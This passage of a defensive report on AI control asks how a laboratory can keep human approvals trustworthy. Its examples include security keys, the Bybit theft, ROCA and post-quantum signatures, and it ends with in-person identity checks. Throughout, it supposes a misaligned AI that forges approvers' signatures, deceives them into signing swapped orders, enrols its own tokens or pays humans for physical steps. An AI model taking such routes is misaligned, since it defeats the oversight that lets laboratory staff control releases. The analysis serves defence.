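Later evidence points the same way, although much of it comes from companies that sell login products. Google gave security keys to all 85,000 of its employees in 2017 and afterwards reported no successful phishing of their accounts, according to The Next Web. Okta's *The most targeted companies choose phishing resistant MFA* (2025) followed 35 organisations that the 2022 attackers targeted between that year and early 2024. Okta, whose login pages the attackers had copied, measured the share of users enrolled in phishing-resistant login, which, like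 a security key, works only on the genuine site. The median share rose from 23% before Okta's first warning to 95% in March 2024. This rise shows that worried companies chose phishing-resistant login, but it doesn't show how well the login protected them.

*Unmasking Organizations' Security Postures* (2025) comes closer to measuring success, by examining phishing attempts that only phishing-resistant login stopped. These attempts had already got past email filters and other defences, and had fooled the user. Beek reports in *Advanced security isn't stopping ancient phishing tactics* that the researchers, who work at Okta, searched 26 months of records from the company's FastPass login app. With help from security analysts, a language model and customers, they confirmed which failed logins were attacks. The study supports tying a login to the website's address, but it can't show what a separate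 device adds, because FastPass is software.

Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reports that multifactor login can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. But those attacks include crude password guessing, which almost any second factor stops, so the figure is a poor guide to how a determined attacker would fare. Phishing-resistant, passwordless login is stronger, but most workers don't have it. Okta's *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (2025) found that the share of workforce users who do rose from 8.6% to 14.0% in a year.

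Attackers have responded by steering people away from the strong login. In a campaign that Computer Weekly covered, an attacker posing as the chief executive invited staff to a new chat workspace and asked them not to use FastPass, claiming a technical problem. Anyone who complied would have typed a password into a fake page. Okta's *Threat actors* recommends making the system refuse weaker logins, because they still work even after everyone is enrolled in the strong one.

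SpyCloud's *Phishing Pulse Report* (2026) warns that hardware keys defeat relayed login pages but not "device code phishing". A television or other device without a keyboard often logs in by displaying a short code, which its owner types into the real website on a phone or laptop. A fraudster can start such a login on his own machine and persuade a victim to type in the code. The website is genuine, so her key signs as it should, and the site lets the fraudster's machine in because she approved the login herself.

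### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion through a more elaborate version of the same mistake. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft recorded up to then. The most detailed public account is *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), written for the security firm NCC Group.

Bybit kept the money in a "cold" wallet, which holds funds offline until people approve a transfer. The wallet was a program on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared public ledger, and carried out an order only if at least three of Bybit's authorised signers had signed it. The signers reviewed each order on a web page run by Safe, which made the wallet software, then signed it with their own keys. At least one signer, chief executive Ben Zhou, kept his key on a Ledger hardware wallet.

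On 21 February, the signers set out to make a routine transfer to one of Bybit's more active wallets. Attackers had already got into the computer of a Safe developer and changed the code of the web page. The investigators at Sygnia, whose report DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* quotes, found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. The page worked normally for Safe's other customers, but when a Bybit signer approved an order from the cold wallet, the altered code did the following:

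1. It saved a copy of the genuine order.
2. It put a different order in its place and sent that one for signing.
3. After the signer approved it, the code restored the genuine order on the page and attached the new signature.

The next signer therefore saw the genuine order too, and the code repeated the swap.

| Part of the order | What the web page showed | What the signer signed |
|---|---|---|
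| Destination | Bybit's other wallet | A program written by the attackers |
| Amount | The planned transfer | Zero |
| Type of operation | 0, an ordinary transfer | 1, run that program with the cold wallet's own powers |

The order was for zero money, but it gave the attackers control of the cold wallet. The wallet looked up its operating rules at an address stored in the first slot of its memory. The order ran a function in the attackers' program that had the same name as the standard function for sending tokens, "transfer", but only overwrote that slot. The wallet then followed rules the attackers had written, and they emptied it, taking assets that included 401,347 ether, Ethereum's currency. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a hacking group backed by North Korea.

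The attackers got three authorised people to sign the wrong order, without forging any signatures or stealing the signers' keys. Requiring three signers didn't help because all three relied on the same web page. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once.

A hardware wallet has its own screen, so it should have exposed the switch. Zhou, who signed last, said in a livestream that he had not checked the transaction on his Ledger before signing, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. Checking might not have revealed the switch, however. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed how the two orders would have appeared on different devices. Some could display the parts of the order, while others would have required blind signing, with nothing readable on the screen. Even on the better devices, the warning signs were an unfamiliar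 address, a block of raw data and a 1 where routine transfers have a 0. Bybit had also signed a legitimate order of type 1 in January, so a careful signer might have approved this one. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) also attributes the hack to both the altered page and the limits of blind signing.

Rivas and colleagues fault the signers for trusting the page, but they also consider blind signing "highly likely to occur" and recommend planning for it. Bybit needed only simple transfers, so it could have used a wallet limited to those, and a device could then have shown every order in plain words. An internal service could also have checked each order against fixed rules before it went out. Both remedies are more promising than telling signers to be careful, because they would still work if the signers were careless.

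For the laboratory, this means limiting what a signature can authorise. A signed order to the file server might contain only the names of a model and a recipient. If the same signature could also replace the program that checks signatures, which is roughly what happened at Bybit, the laboratory would lose control over every later order by approving one it had misread. The Bybit attackers first broke into a supplier, which an AI that already controlled the approvers' computers wouldn't need to do.

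### From logging in to approving single actions

After an ordinary login, the website gives the browser a session, a temporary pass that can last for hours or days. An AI agent working inside that session can do whatever its user is allowed to do, without another touch of the token. Per-action signing addresses this by requiring a new signature for each risky action.

Existing keys can already do a version of this. Instead of a purely random challenge, the service sends a numerical fingerprint of the order:

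challenge = H("release Model 4 to Company A", date, random number)

The signature then covers the order as well as the login page's address.

In July 2026, Yubico released version 5.8 of its YubiKey firmware with this kind of approval in mind. It uses the new CTAP 2.3 standard and a developer preview of a WebAuthn extension for signing. An article republished on the FIDO Alliance's site describes a touch on the new key as proof that "a human consciously authorized that specific action", but by W3C's definitions, a touch proves only presence. The new firmware can tie that touch to an action, but a YubiKey still has no screen, so it doesn't meet the trusted-display condition. An AI that controls the computer could therefore have her sign the order for Company B. The laboratory would then hold valid cryptographic evidence that she had approved Company B, and she would have a hard time proving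 otherwise.

Asking for a touch at every step would also make an agent nearly useless. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes requiring human signatures only at the start of a task and for its riskiest steps. Coding agents today often log in with secret strings stored on a developer's computer, and anyone who copies such a string can use it from anywhere. The design replaces these strings with keys in secure hardware. A separate program, the authenticator, uses the keys on the agent's behalf, and the agent never holds one. The software that launches the agent supplies the address of each service, as a browser does for a person, so a misled agent can't obtain a login for a fake site.

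A task begins with a mandate that a person signs with an ordinary passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take and the actions that need fresh approval, and it sets an expiry date. For example, a developer might let an agent edit two named projects until Friday but require it to ask before publishing anything. If the agent passes some of the work to another agent, the second agent's mandate can't be broader than the first agent's.

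For routine actions, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs without asking anyone. For an action on the fresh-approval list, it first sends a description of the action to the developer's phone, which Ganesan calls step-up approval. The developer's passkey then signs a numerical fingerprint of a record that includes the service, the action, the service's challenge and a counter. The service checks all of these, so the approval works only once and only for that action. The record also has two flags, one showing that the agent is acting within its mandate and the other that a human approved this particular action.

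Ganesan compares the design with five recent security incidents and judges that it would have blocked three and limited the damage in the other two. One of the incidents was a worm that stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their software. The design would have required separate human approval for each publication. Ganesan has not built a full version, so these judgments are untested. The paper also leaves it to future user studies to find out whether people would read the step-up requests carefully.

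Ganesan excludes attackers with administrator control of the developer's machine, which is a more serious limitation for controlling AI. An AI with that control could take over the authenticator and send the phone a harmless description with the fingerprint of a harmful action. To prevent this, the phone would have to compute the fingerprint itself from the text on its screen. An ordinary passkey doesn't do that, since it signs whatever challenge it receives. Step-up approval would still force the AI to deceive a person on a second device, which is better than a session where no one has to act.

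In February 2026, Goldhaber wrote in the newsletter *Gold Takes* about the importance of physical touch for proving that someone is human. A laboratory could apply that idea by requiring a person to touch a hardware token to sign any change to the main branch, the official version of a project's code from which developers build the finished program. Agents could write freely on other branches, but the server holding the code would reject any change to the main branch that lacked the token's signature.

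Requiring a token touch to merge code is attractive because it creates a single, well-known checkpoint. The touch would show that a person approved the merge, so an AI could not quietly merge its own work. But a single change may run to thousands of lines, which no token can usefully display. Catching unsafe code would therefore depend on how well somebody had read it and whether their computer had shown them the actual code. The rule would also not cover code that an agent runs directly from its own branch, so the laboratory would need a separate check on what its machines may run.

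### OpenAI's rule for its cybersecurity customers

OpenAI now requires some customers to use hardware-backed logins. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), gives vetted security researchers models that are more capable or more permissive in security work. Someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code may want to repair the code or attack it, so OpenAI relies partly on knowing who is asking. Anyone who stole a member's account would get the same access.

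OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) set out the first version of the rule. From 1 June 2026, individual members using the most capable models had to turn on a setting that disables passwords, shortens sessions and requires a passkey or a security key. Passkeys held in software still qualified. Organisations could instead declare that their login systems were phishing-resistant. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members have needed a hardware-backed passkey since 1 September, and that those without one return to standard model access. According to another article on the FIDO Alliance's site, the hardware requirement is meant to make accounts harder to steal and resell, because nobody can copy the credential.

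The record of the past few years suggests that the rule should work well for this purpose. It doesn't stop a vetted member from misusing the models. OpenAI has separate measures for that, including training its models to refuse clearly malicious requests and running automated monitors.

The key also does nothing to constrain a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It controls who can give the model instructions, but not what the model does with them. Even when the customer is genuine, a misaligned model can act throughout the session that the customer's tap opened. Under OpenAI's rule, the tap authorises a login and none of the actions that follow it. That is a smaller role than the one described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI requires stronger authentication for users of its most powerful AI models*, where Yubico's tap is "a vital circuit breaker"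 that ensures a verified human authorises high-consequence AI actions.

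## What is left if AI breaks the cryptography inside the token?

A server checks a token's signature using only the public key, so anyone who can work out the secret key from the public one can sign on any computer, without the token. In the toy example with the public key 33, finding the secret key only required factoring 33 into 3 and 11. If an AI could do the same with the head of security's real key, it could forge her signature, and the server could release the model's files without anyone touching her token.

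A trusted display would not help, because she would never receive a request to read. Requiring signatures from three people would not help much either if their tokens all used the same broken scheme, which would be another common-cause failure. The counter in each FIDO2 signature might give a warning, but only after the files were gone. If the AI's forgery used a higher count than her token had reached, her next genuine signature would look out of date.

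### The ROCA flaw

In 2017, researchers found that they could compute the secret keys of millions of secure chips from their public keys. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, described the flaw, which became known as ROCA after the paper's title. The chips came from Infineon, one of the three largest makers of secure chips, and devices containing the faulty software had passed American and international security certification.

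The two secret factors behind a real RSA key are large prime numbers. Finding them by trial is slow on a small chip, and Infineon's software seems to have used a shortcut. Every prime it produced had the form

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is a known number, the product of the first several dozen primes or more (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on), and "mod M" means the remainder on division by M. The chip chose only k and a at random. For a 512-bit key, the shortest the paper analyses, each prime is 256 bits long but contains only 99 bits of randomness.

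An example with a small M, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, shows how this weakness can be detected from the public key. When divided by 210, a properly chosen large prime can leave any of 48 remainders, but one from the faulty software can leave only the 12 that powers of 65537 leave. The public key contains the product of two such primes, which also leaves one of those 12 remainders, so anyone can test a key for the flaw. A quarter of sound keys would fail this test by chance if M were 210, but only one in 2^154 would with the real M for a 512-bit key.

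To recover the secret, an attacker guesses the remainder when one of the primes is divided by M. A method devised by the mathematician Don Coppersmith can then find the whole prime if the guess supplies about half of the information in it. M leaves too many possible remainders to test, so Nemec and colleagues used a smaller number that divides M. It still supplied enough information about the prime but left far fewer possible remainders.

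Breaking a 2048-bit key, the most common length at the time, would take at most 100 years on one processor core, and half that on average. But the work divides easily, so a thousand cores would need about 18 days on average. A 1024-bit key would take less than three months on a single core.

The chips never leaked a key. An attestation that a key was created inside the device and couldn't leave it would have been true but useless. Certification also missed the flaw, although the software dated from 2012 or earlier. Nemec and colleagues found it without seeing the code, by studying statistical patterns in keys the chips produced.

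### How Estonia repaired its identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to log in and sign documents at thousands of public and private services. The researchers warned the government on 30 August 2017, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). The flaw affected about 800,000 cards, held by more than half of the country's 1.3 million people.

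An attacker needed only a cardholder's public key and a lot of computing power, so the Estonian government closed its public database of keys, according to The Register's *Kurat võtku! Estonia identifies security risk in almost 750,000 ID cards* (2017). This could only delay attacks, because other people already had copies of the keys.

The Estonian Information System Authority and Estonian companies wrote a software update that let cardholders keep their cards and renew their certificates, the signed statements that tie a public key to a person. The update was possible partly by luck. The authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) notes that the damage would have been much worse without the several cryptographic libraries in the card's built-in software.

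Renewals began on 31 October, and from 3 November, nine weeks after the warning, the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. People could renew at home with a card reader or at a police service point, including temporary ones in shopping centres at weekends. By the end of March 2018, cardholders had renewed 494,000 cards, or 95% of those in electronic use, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). The government then revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 other cards. It knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

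The revoked cards stayed valid as identity and travel documents. An official who compares a photograph with a face doesn't need the card's secret key.

A laboratory might have a harder time than Estonia, which made its repair before anybody was known to have broken a key. If an AI could already forge the old tokens' signatures, a signed request for a new token would no longer show who had sent it. The AI could enrol a key of its own if staff were allowed to renew from home, so they would have to collect their new tokens in person.

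### The findings of December 2026

ROCA was one company's mistake, and properly made RSA keys were unaffected. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 are in the mathematics itself. Anthropic (2026) reported that the two companies' researchers had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses "have always existed", so the remedy is to change algorithms rather than fix a faulty chip.

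The companies had told the US government first. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from the Americans. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that it was new and valid, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. By 5 December, the companies and agencies had disclosed the following:

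| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Which algorithms are weak? | Some that are in use, but nobody official has named them |
| Do the weaknesses extend to the US post-quantum standards? | No |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Whitehouse declined to say |
| How does an attack work? | Withheld |
| What would an attack cost? | Not disclosed |
| When did the companies find the weaknesses? | "In recent months", with exact dates withheld |
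| Could an attacker forge a token's signature? | Not disclosed |

Post-quantum standards are algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, which could in theory break much of today's public-key cryptography. They use different mathematics, so they also avoid the new weaknesses.

The three US agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA as calling the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat". These statements are compatible because replacing cryptography takes years and has to start before an attack is practical.

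The US standards body, NIST (2026), also urged organisations to speed up, and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST seems to have been referring to different research, which Anthropic had published on 30 November, on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. Whitehouse confirmed that the undisclosed discovery was separate from that work. Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadline was not optional. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

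Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. AI laboratories have more reason to worry, because the models that found the weaknesses run on the laboratories' own computers, where approval steps may depend on the affected algorithms. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. But restricting access does little to stop a model that can rediscover the weaknesses. Nobody has reported an AI using such a weakness to forge an approval. Even so, a laboratory should not rely on old signature schemes to contain models that may be able to break them.

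### Post-quantum tokens

NIST published two post-quantum signature standards in 2024. ML-DSA, the general-purpose one, relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on the functions that reduce data to a numerical fingerprint. The elliptic-curve signatures common in security keys typically take 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA needs 2,420 and the smallest of SLH-DSA 7,856. The extra length hardly matters to a server, but it can strain a token's chip, which has little memory and power.

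The FIDO standards can accommodate new algorithms without a redesign. During registration, the website lists the algorithms it accepts, and the token creates a key for one it supports. In 2023, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich released prototype software for a security key that signed everything twice, once with an elliptic-curve scheme and once with the forerunner of ML-DSA. If the server requires both signatures, a forger would have to break both schemes, which is useful while neither is fully trusted.

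Secure chips have also begun to gain post-quantum features, but not always the signatures that a token needs. In early 2025, Infineon obtained a high-level certificate for a chip running ML-KEM, which lets two machines agree on an encryption key but doesn't produce signatures. A laboratory that buys a "quantum-safe" token should therefore check that the token can sign with a post-quantum scheme and that the maker's attestation uses one too, because an AI could otherwise forge the attestation.

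The new schemes may not last either. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme not yet in use. The company said that its November research lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind that ML-DSA uses, although it had no practical consequences for today's systems. In *Cryptographic agility* (2026), the NCSC now recommends "cryptographic agility", the ability to change algorithms without rebuilding a system.

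Many tokens are not agile. Nobody can update the firmware of a YubiKey after it leaves the factory, so a new algorithm means a new device. Tokens that do accept updates usually check the maker's signature on each one. If that signature uses a broken scheme, an AI could install its own software on the token. For the laboratory, replacement would involve these steps:

1. List every system that accepts a token's signature, including the ones that enrol new tokens.
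2. Update those systems to check post-quantum signatures.
3. Hand each approver a new token in person, and record its public key by a route the AI can't alter.
4. Delete the old public keys and refuse the old algorithms.

The last step, rejecting the old tokens, is easy to put off because it locks out anyone who hasn't switched. But until the system rejects them, the AI can ignore the new tokens and forge signatures from the old ones. Estonia faced the same choice when it suspended ID cards that people were still using.

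A June 2026 US executive order requires the most important systems to adopt post-quantum encryption keys by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031. Encryption is more urgent for most organisations, because an adversary can record secret messages now and decrypt them later. An AI can't use a future breakthrough to approve a transfer today, but it could use a single forged signature to send out a model that nobody can recall. A laboratory therefore has more reason than most organisations to replace its signatures early.

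### Which checks survive

Suppose that an AI can compute the secret key behind any signature the laboratory uses. The main checks would fare as follows:

| Check | Does it depend on public-key signatures? | What the AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Token press | Yes, for FIDO2 keys and most signing devices | Approve orders without the token |
| Signed log | Yes | Write false entries with valid signatures |
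| Combination safe | No, if the lock is mechanical | Nothing to the lock |
| In-person meeting | No | Forge a signed record of what people agreed |
| Hand-carried paper | No, if a person reads it and acts on it | Nothing to the paper |
| Power switch | No, if a person cuts the circuit by hand | Forge a signed order to restore power |

The signed log is the only one of these that can be compromised retroactively. An AI that obtained the key in March could write a January entry with a valid signature. A copy printed in January and kept in a safe would expose the change, as long as the AI had not altered the log before it was printed.

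Whether a safe still helps also depends on what it contains. Locking up a token doesn't help if the AI can compute the key inside it, and the same is true of keys that staff create and use offline. But a safe protects files as well as it did before if it holds their only copy, or a sealed code that a person must type on a keyboard connected only to the file server.

Some devices, such as the bank card reader, don't use public keys, so an attacker has none to start from. But the reader shares a secret with the bank's server, and an AI that broke into the server could copy it. The codes also depend on shared-key cryptography. Anthropic's July research included a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher, though it did not affect the full version.

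A laboratory could require both a token press and a paper order delivered by someone the file server's operator knows. Forging the signature would then not be enough, because the operator would also refuse a paper order from a stranger. The paper route has to stay in regular use. When Estonia reviewed its card crisis, it found that meeting face to face and signing by hand were no longer acceptable substitutes for the card in most of the nearly 5,000 services that relied on it. A laboratory releases its most valuable files far less often than Estonians use their cards, so it can keep using the slower method.

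## Can an AI pass a check that requires a person to be there?

An operator who takes a paper order from the head of security relies on three beliefs: that a living person is standing there, that this person is the head of security, and that she means to approve this release. Each belief needs its own evidence, because a stranger can be alive and present, and the real head of security can approve an order she has misread.

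Companies that sell biometric checks, which measure a body part such as a face or finger, have begun to make similar distinctions. Gervais (2026), in *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask*, argues that such checks must establish that a human is present and link deliberate approval to a specific action. The biometrics firm iProov has proposed a protocol with that aim. According to McConvey (2026), in *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*, it would bind a machine-readable description of the action to a provider's assertion that a human was present and approved. The service would still have to trust the provider about both the presence and the approval.

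### How identity proofing works

Identity proofing means establishing who somebody is before giving them an account or a token. The main American rules are in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which security staff often call by their number, SP 800-63-4. NIST's *Identity Proofing Overview* divides the process into three steps:

1. Resolution: collect enough documents and details to single out one real person.
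2. Validation: check that the documents are genuine and that the details match reliable records.
3. Verification: check that the person presenting the documents is their rightful owner.

A stolen passport can pass the first two steps because it is a genuine document about a real person, so only verification can expose the thief.

NIST also sorts proofing by where it happens and whether an agent of the organisation attends.

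| | Nobody attends | An agent attends |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | Software checks documents and a face through the applicant's own device | The agent talks to the applicant by video, on the applicant's own device |
| On site | The applicant uses the organisation's kiosk | The agent is in the room, or appears by video on the organisation's kiosk |

Remote and on-site proofing differ mainly in who controls the place and the equipment. In a remote session the applicant supplies the camera and the computer, so software on that computer can replace the picture before the proofing agent sees it. NIST requires defences against this substitution, but they have to improve as forgery methods do.

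NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sets three levels of rigour, and only the highest, IAL3, rules out remote identity proofing. When the agent and applicant are in the same room, the agent inspects the applicant's finger or face for putty, glue or other unnatural material, and confirms that the biometric sample comes from the applicant. Agents also train to notice coercion and manipulation. The organisation keeps the sample and gives the applicant her first token during an attended visit. If it issues the token in a separate session, it must first match her to that sample.

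NIST bans the use of security questions to verify identity at any level. This rule is sensible for a laboratory, where an AI that can read staff email may know the answers.

An IAL3 check can count as on site even if the agent attends by video, as long as the applicant uses a kiosk that the organisation controls. The kiosk needs built-in scanners and protection against tampering, and the agent has to watch every step. Trust Swiftly, which sells this service, advertises more than 200 portable kits that it ships to homes and offices in all 50 US states and at least 32 countries. Each kit has an iPad and a passport reader.

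A remote check using a kit in someone's home may be a reasonable compromise for fighting ordinary fraud, but it gives up most of what presence adds against an AI. The agent still judges a picture, and the decision still travels over a network. The company also has less control over a room in someone's home than over an office. A laboratory that wants a residual control should put the agent and the applicant in the same room.

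NIST's middle level allows a simpler physical step, posting a code to an address the organisation has checked. NIST judges that this provides "reasonable deterrence against scaled, high-volume attacks", although relatives can intercept the letter and fraudsters can redirect the mail. That deterrence matters less against an AI that wants to impersonate one head of security, because it only needs someone to collect one envelope.

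### Enrolment and recovery

Careful enrolment does little good if an impostor can talk the help desk into replacing a token.

Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, blames this kind of failure for a cyberattack in August 2023. It sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, in July 2025, as Atkins (2025), in *Clorox's $380M Suit Says Cognizant Gave Hackers Passwords*, reported. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the calls, which Clorox has on tape. On 11 August, a caller posing as an employee asked for a new password. The lawsuit alleges that over several calls that day, help-desk staff did the following without checking who was calling:

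1. They reset the employee's passwords for the login system and the company's private network.
2. They reset the employee's second login factor, and later reset it again.
3. They changed the phone number that received the employee's login codes.

The attacker used this account to find an IT security employee and also got the help desk to reset that person's logins. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion within three hours, but it had to take its systems offline and process orders by hand. It is claiming $380 million. Cognizant replies that Clorox had hired it only for a narrow set of help-desk services and had an "inept internal cybersecurity system".

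Nobody has suggested that the caller needed a cloned voice. Even if the help desk had followed its rules, it might not have stopped an AI. When Clorox's verification tool was unavailable, the help desk was supposed to ask for the employee's username and manager's name, and an AI on the company's network could look up both.

Under NIST's rules, the recovery process for an account with the strongest type of login depends on how its owner enrolled. If she enrolled at IAL3, the organisation must match her against the biometric sample it took then. If she enrolled at a lower level, the account follows the same recovery rules as one with a weaker login. NIST also requires a notice by post when somebody recovers an account with the strongest type of login. That notice could alert the head of security to a fraud, but the AI might have sent the model's files before the letter arrived.

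A laboratory can avoid most emergencies by enrolling two tokens for each approver on the same day and keeping one in a safe. If both are lost, the approver should have to come in person to replace them, and somebody who knows her should be in the room.

### Workers nobody had met

A company can also issue a genuine token to the wrong person. North Korea earns money by placing IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025) reports that the security firm CrowdStrike had investigated more than 320 such hires. The workers use the identity of a living or dead American and make matching documents, including fake IDs, many of whose photographs have the same tablecloth in the background.

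Some of the workers use deepfake video in job interviews. Others have an accomplice appear on camera while the real worker moves the technical discussion to a phone call or chat, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Deepfake-detection software would not flag the accomplice's face, because it is real.

Once hired, the worker needs a company laptop that appears to be in the United States. The employer mails it to an American helper, who keeps it running at home and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. Christina Chapman, who did this in Arizona, labeled each laptop with the associated employer and stolen identity, according to Fortune (2025). Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026) notes that one worker may hold several jobs at once.

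American courts have sentenced a number of helpers, including these:

| Helper | Role | Scale | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | Kept laptops at home | 309 companies | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | Ran laptop farms | More than 100 companies, at least 80 stolen identities | 108 and 92 months |
| Oleksandr Didenko | Sold stolen identities | 40 companies | 60 months |
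| Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince | Kept laptops at home | $1.2 million in wages between them | 18 months each |

The Wangs' scheme brought in more than $5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. National Law Review's *DOJ’s Big Win in North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* (2026) gives their sentences. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income* covers Didenko's case, and HSToday's *DOJ Sentences 2 Men in North Korean Remote IT Worker Scheme* covers Knoot and Prince. Daily Security Review's *Two Americans Jailed for Running North Korean IT Worker Laptop Farms* counts Knoot and Prince as the seventh and eighth laptop-farm operators to go to prison in 2026. The prosecutions have not ended the problem. Agencies from 11 countries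 issued a joint alert about it on 31 July 2026, according to Nametag's *Black Hat Dispatch*.

The employers checked documents, faces on screens and postal addresses. The fraudsters needed someone in America only to receive a laptop and look after it, so they paid only for that. If a laboratory hired one of these fraudulent workers and gave him a token, his signatures would pass every cryptographic test.

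### Employers bring back the meeting

Some companies have responded by requiring new employees to appear in person. KnowBe4, a security training firm, hired a North Korean worker in 2024 after four video interviews. It then decided to send new employees' laptops to a nearby parcel shop, where they have to show photo identification. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in August 2025 that new staff must come to the United States for orientation, and that people with access to sensitive systems must give fingerprints.

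The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that about 30% of the employers using one Dallas recruiter wanted to meet job candidates in person, up from 5% in 2024. Many employers do this mainly to stop candidates from getting answers from AI during the interview, so the figure doesn't measure concern about false identities. However, in a 2025 survey of 3,000 job candidates by the research firm Gartner, 6% admitted that they had posed as somebody else in an interview or had somebody pose as them.

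These steps help more when someone can check that the same person appears at each meeting. A clerk at a parcel shop can compare a face with a document but doesn't know whose face appeared in the interviews. A manager who interviewed a candidate in person can tell whether the same woman turns up on the first day of work. NIST's IAL3 requires keeping a biometric sample, which allows a similar comparison.

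### Substitutes for turning up

A liveness check tests whether the subject in front of a sensor is a living person or a photograph, mask or video. In the experiment by Firc and colleagues, asking callers to move their heads helped software catch face swaps, but individual tricks can quickly stop working. In Arizona State University's *Grounding media in the human body in the age of AI*, the engineer Visar Berisha recalls a viral video in which an interviewer exposed a fake job candidate by asking him to wave a hand in front of his face, a trick that no longer worked two months later.

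Berisha's team has developed OriginStory, a sensor that checks whether a voice is coming from a human body rather than looking for flaws in a picture or recording. It combines a microphone with a small radar that measures the movement of the speaker's mouth and throat, the vibration of the vocal folds, the heartbeat and the breathing, and it checks that these signals fit the sound of the voice. If an AI played a cloned voice through a loudspeaker, there would be no body producing the matching signals.

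The developers built the device's algorithms on data from about 100 people. They report good results in controlled settings, but these are their own results and the device is still a prototype. Even if it worked perfectly, it would not detect a hired person reading the AI's words aloud, because a living human would be speaking. The device also has to send its verdict to the other end of the call as data, so the verdict would need a signature that an AI could not forge. One advantage over a button is that the signed words can specify what is being approved. If the head of security said "release Model 4 to Company A" and the device signed those words, the approval would name the company.

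World, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, takes another approach. Its app stores an iris-scan credential called World ID. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes new tools that combine such credentials with liveness checks, and *Zoom can now tell you for sure* (Hale, 2026) covers the use of World ID in video calls.

World also offers a package that makes an AI agent's actions depend on a World ID proof. Breckenridge and colleagues found that this package does not establish that a person approved the action. A tap on the screen is easy to simulate, and the AI agent itself writes the description that the World app displays. The app can compare a live selfie with the picture from enrolment, but only if the user's computer requests it, and the proof does not record whether the comparison was made. A later version, not yet released,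 would replace the proof with an ordinary World ID login, which doesn't show the user the action.

These gaps are partly fixable. Under a draft specification, secure hardware in the phone would sign a statement about whether a biometric check took place. Breckenridge and colleagues conclude that a service could get strong protection for actions registered with World in advance if it required this statement and evidence that the app and phone were genuine.

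World's credential, however, is meant to help websites limit each human to one account. It doesn't try to stop people from delegating to AI, and one of World's products links an AI agent's wallet to a verified human. A laboratory, by contrast, needs to know which human gave approval.

| Check | Is there a living body? | Whose is it? | What do they mean to approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness check by camera | Probably, until forgery improves | Known only if there is a stored face to compare | Unknown |
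| Radar and microphone | Yes, in early tests | Unknown | Known if they say the order aloud |
| World ID | Yes, at enrolment | Unknown, except that each person enrols once | Unknown |
| Meeting a colleague in person | Yes | Known if the colleague knows them | Known if the colleague asks about the order |

### Paying people to do the physical part

In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office. When the shelves needed filling, the model emailed people at Andon Labs, a partner company, who did the work for an hourly fee. Everyone involved knew that an AI was in charge. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, offers similar help by letting AI agents hire strangers for errands.

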